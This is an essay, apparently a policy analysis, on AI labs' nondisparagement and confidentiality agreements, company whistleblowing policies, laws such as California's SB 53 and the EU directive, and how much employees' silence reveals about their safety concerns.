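Before Anthropic's statement, outsiders had little evidence beyond the OpenAI documents. Nondisparagement and confidentiality terms are common in severance agreements, so it was quite likely that at least one other lab used them. Threats to vested equity are rare, and OpenAI's use of one was little evidence about its competitors, so the better guess was that other labs did not make them. Both guesses would have been right about Anthropic. The documents did not justify concluding that OpenAI was uniquely bad and that former staff of other labs could speak freely, or that every lab was probably threatening its employees' equity.

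The labs' silence about their contracts was weak evidence that the contracts had no non-disparagement terms. By its own account, Anthropic started removing such terms two weeks after Piper's first report, but it did not say so publicly until Habryka raised the matter. Anyone who had concluded from its silence in June that it had no such terms would have repeated the mistake people had made about OpenAI's former staff, which was to assume that those who said nothing had nothing to disclose.

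The OpenAI disclosures should also have changed how outsiders interpreted silence at other labs. Suppose that before May an outsider thought there was a 5% chance that one contract bound all 20 people who had left some other lab. Their silence would have favoured the calmer hypothesis by about 6 to 1. If the news about OpenAI raised that chance to 50%, the ratio would fall to 1.9 to 1, even though the outsider had learned nothing directly about the other lab.

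A clause weakens the evidence from silence less if it covers only some of the employees who left. If five of the 20 had signed and the other 15 were free to speak, the ratio would be about 5 to 1, assuming the five were no more worried than the rest. But if the lab had dismissed the five after disagreements about safety, they might have been most of the critics, and the silence of the other 15 would be little evidence of what the five thought.

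Outsiders had at least one useful report about Google DeepMind, from Irving, who had worked there after leaving OpenAI. He wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he had never been under any nondisparagement agreement. His only restriction from Alphabet, Google's parent company, was a temporary nonsolicitation term, which he called "way more normal". His case showed that Google DeepMind did not impose a lifelong ban on criticism on everyone who left, though others may have signed one.

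## What lab staff may say in 2026

Since 2024, lab employees have gained safer ways to report a danger to managers or the government, but their freedom to tell the public has changed less. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken nondisparagement clauses out of their standard agreements, but confidentiality agreements remain common, and Meta has enforced a nondisparagement clause against a former director. What outsiders can infer from a person's silence therefore depends on where they worked and on contracts the labs have mostly kept private.

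### What the five labs have published

The most detailed comparison is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the average of all 29 scores, with earlier figures from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). It also gives separate scores for two of the points, which are whether the company states that gag clauses cannot prevent safety reports and whether it protects people who responsibly go to the media after other channels fail or when danger is imminent.

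| Company | Average, late 2025 | Average, mid-2026 | Exceptions to gag clauses, 2026 | Protection for going public, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave a zero where it found no information, so a zero may mean only that a company has not disclosed its rules. The institute also scored companies on what they have written down, which can differ a good deal from how they treat people.

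OpenAI has published the most about what its staff may say. In January 2026 it replaced a three-page policy with its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy lets staff report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, or use an anonymous internal hotline. It also lists "media leaks" of confidential information as an example of misconduct. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

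OpenAI told the institute that it no longer has nondisparagement clauses except in mutual agreements with employees. It did not say how many such agreements exist or who signed them. When OpenAI released former employees from their nondisparagement clauses in May 2024, it excluded people with mutual agreements, who probably included several senior staff. An ordinary former OpenAI researcher's silence is therefore better evidence of their views on risk than it was in early 2024, but this may not be true for the most senior former staff.

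Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under a separate policy that it has not released.

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), an earlier survey, asked whether any agreements contained nondisparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Anthropic appears to have answered that none did. Taken literally, this would mean staff may publish confidential safety information. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic redacts its own risk reports to protect details of its training methods, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains. Anthropic was more likely thinking of nondisparagement clauses or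 of concerns reported inside the company. In 2024 it promised not to enforce old nondisparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns, but it did not make clear whether it would enforce them on other subjects.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and relies on Google's code of conduct and internal documents. In the 2025 survey it answered that its agreements limit public disclosure but not reports to managers or regulators, and in 2026 it reported no changes. The question combined nondisparagement with confidentiality, so it is unclear from the answer whether former staff may use public information to criticise the company. Its perfect score for protecting people who go public is based on the company's description of policies that outsiders cannot read.

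Meta also keeps its main policy internal. It told the institute that it was developing a way for employees to report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and that every report would ultimately go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Its treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, probably matters more to anyone thinking of speaking out. She wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta invoked the nondisparagement agreement from her departure, and an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. Her lawyer says he isn't allowed to promote the book either.

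Wynn-Williams did not work on AI safety, so her case does not show how Meta would treat an AI researcher. But Meta's staff can see that their employer enforces its contracts, whereas no evidence has surfaced that OpenAI ever cancelled a critic's equity. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's enforcement undermined its otherwise reasonable policy.

Outsiders know the least about xAI. It has not published a policy, although it has said that employees may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In the 2025 survey, it reported a policy that covered breaches of the law but not of its own safety framework. It appears to have skipped the question about gag clauses, and it did not return the 2026 survey. It is therefore unclear whether a contract helps explain why xAI's staff were missing from *Pacing the Frontier*.

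### What the law protects

The state laws of 2019 and 2020 covered misconduct in ordinary workplaces. Four other sets of rules bear more directly on AI labs.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who manage critical safety risks, and other employees in some cases | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues | In force since January 2026 |
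| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI employees | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations | The federal government, including Congress | A bill, with no known progress beyond a Senate committee |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | Employers and authorities, and the public in limited cases | In force |

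In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's allegedly restrictive nondisclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). The SEC's rule forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting possible securities violations to it. As Whistleblower Network News explains, a restrictive agreement can violate the rule even if the company never enforces the agreement, and the SEC has fined at least one privately held company for violating it.

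The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said OpenAI had made employees give up the awards that federal law offers whistleblowers, which can reach 30% of a penalty. The General Release that OpenAI used in 2024 did make an exception for government agencies, so the allegations probably concerned earlier or different agreements. The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

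A ruling against OpenAI would not have freed staff to discuss safety in general. A researcher can tell the SEC that a lab misled its investors about safety, but a reckless testing schedule might not violate securities law.

SB 53 deals with AI directly. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that the law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. According to the text on FindLaw, a company may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting that a catastrophic risk in its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. Nor may it punish an employee who makes such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

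SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. SB 53 may not protect a researcher who says the lab's testing is sloppy but cannot connect this to such an incident.

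"Covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. All employees whose contracts fall under California law may report breaches of SB 53 itself, but only covered employees may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. It is unclear how many people count as covered, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as too narrow. It also does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI silenced with its exit papers.

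Companies must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these concerns internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the related duties, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI's new policy did not promise either, although the company may provide them in practice. However, OpenAI seems to let all employees use its anonymous channel, which is more than the law requires. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions.

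The federal bill would apply beyond California and also protect former employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups later backed it. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presented the bill as a response to the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements. In mid-2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

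The EU's rules give public statements the most protection. OpenAI summarises them in an appendix for its European staff. An employee may go to the media or a campaign group if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office. It said then that the rules' protection against retaliation would cover reports about the Act from August 2026.

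These rights depend on where a person works. A researcher in one of OpenAI's EU offices could have a protected route to the press in an emergency, but SB 53 would not give one to a colleague in San Francisco with the same information. Google DeepMind's staff in London fall under British whistleblowing law, since Britain has left the EU.

### Why public silence may say less

Most of the new protections cover reports to officials or managers. Such a report may lead to an investigation or a safer product, but outsiders usually hear nothing about it. As more people use these channels, fewer may feel the need to criticise a lab in public.

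In the earlier examples, an employee who is free to criticise the company does so with probability 0.40 if gravely concerned and 0.02 if not. Suppose new channels lead half of the people who would have spoken publicly to report privately instead, and also persuade 30% of the concerned people who would have told nobody to report privately. The share of concerned employees who tell the public or someone in a position to act then rises from 40% to 58%. But the share who speak publicly falls to 20%, so an employee's public silence lowers an outsider's estimate of the probability that the employee is gravely concerned from 0.30 to only 0.26, instead of 0.21.

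The change does not have to go in that direction. Some employees may report a problem internally, get no answer and then go public with more confidence, because they can show that they tried the proper route first. Others may never use the new channels. AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. A company's policy may not be enforceable in court, and its lawyers have to act in the company's interest. The Supreme Court has also ruled that one federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, does not protect people who report only inside their company.

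AIWI also cites research that found that more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Many people who used the recommended route therefore believed that their employer had punished them for it. This does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, because most whistleblowers may start internally.

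Private reports also make it harder to draw conclusions about the company, as opposed to its staff, from employees' silence. The public will hear little criticism if managers fix most of the reported problems, which makes the company safer, or if managers ignore the reports and employees give up. Outsiders would need to know what happened to the reports to tell these situations apart.

### The case for confidentiality

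Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. A competitor who learned how a lab trains its models could copy years of expensive work. Other details could help someone cause serious harm, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI says it prohibits disclosing trade secrets partly because its technology is important to US national security.

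Confidentiality can also make internal debate more honest. Researchers may hesitate to write down a half-formed worry about a new model if a colleague might send it to a journalist. If product teams shut out colleagues who might go public, as Joshua Achiam warned, the employees most worried about safety would lose their influence over decisions and the knowledge that makes their warnings valuable.

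These arguments support confidentiality agreements much more than nondisparagement clauses. A former employee who calls a published testing plan inadequate doesn't reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. A company and an employee might still want a mutual nondisparagement agreement to end a personal dispute, but that doesn't require hiding the agreement's existence from people who later rely on the employee's opinion.

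Trade secrets don't justify blocking reports to the government either. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. But federal law already lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a law enforcement or regulatory agency, as Whistleblower Network News notes. It is harder to decide what staff should be free to tell the public when an agency does not act. Of the rules described here, only the EU's address that question.

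### Making silence more informative

Companies could help outsiders learn more from employees' silence without revealing any secrets. The simplest step is to state that no current or former employee is under a nondisparagement clause. In the earlier example of 20 silent former employees, the outsider assumed an even chance that the same contract had made all of them ten times less likely to criticise the lab. Their silence therefore favoured the calmer hypothesis by only 1.9 to 1. If the company could credibly rule out such a contract, the ratio would rise to 8.6 to 1.

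OpenAI's answer to the institute comes close to such a statement, but because of the exception for mutual agreements, outsiders can't tell which individuals are still bound. Former staff can settle some of these doubts themselves, as the canary proposal asked them to. In a footnote to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, confirmed that he had not signed. The footnote left open whether Helen Toner, another former board member, had. A company could also name the people who remain bound, with their consent, or at least publish how many there are.

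Labs could also publish their standard exit agreements. Recruits would then know before joining what the company would ask of them when they left, and lawyers could check whether the company's public assurances matched the text. If OpenAI had done this in 2019, it would have been harder to mistake its former employees' silence for contentment. But a standard form would not reveal special terms for a senior executive, or a threat to exclude critics from share sales, so the company would also have to disclose how often it departed from the form.

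Outsiders also need information about private reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* discusses having labs publish statistics on internal reports and their outcomes, and AIWI's *AI Companies* asks for something similar. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish such figures annually, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute gave all nine AI companies it assessed a zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. SB 53 should help a little, since it requires California's Attorney General to produce an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year, starting in 2027. A low number of reports could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the channel.

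Anonymous staff surveys could help resolve that ambiguity. The institute's standard of good practice is a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. To interpret public silence, outsiders would also want to know how many employees would criticise the company openly if managers ignored a grave concern. The answers would be hypothetical, and people may overestimate their courage. Even so, outsiders would have a shared first estimate of how many employees would speak out, which they now have to guess.

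Paul Christiano's proposal goes further. It would let employees anonymously dispute a lab's marked public statements, which would make their silence a test of a particular claim. The earlier example assumed that nobody objects to a true statement. In practice, a few employees might object out of spite, confusion or a different reading of the words, so the result depends heavily on who is allowed to object.

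Suppose that a lab lets all 1,000 employees respond to a statement, and that 1% of them would object whether or not it was true. Twenty employees know whether it is true, and each has a 30% chance of objecting if it is false. Outsiders should then expect about ten objections if the statement is true and about 16 if it is false. Exactly ten objections would be only about four times as likely if the statement were true as if it were false.

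If the lab instead invites only the 20 people who know the facts, and none of them objects, that favours the statement by about 1,000 to 1, provided that they decide independently and trust the promise of anonymity. That trust would be harder to earn in such a small group, because managers could often guess who had objected. The lab would also have to let somebody else choose which statements to mark, because otherwise it could leave out the doubtful ones.
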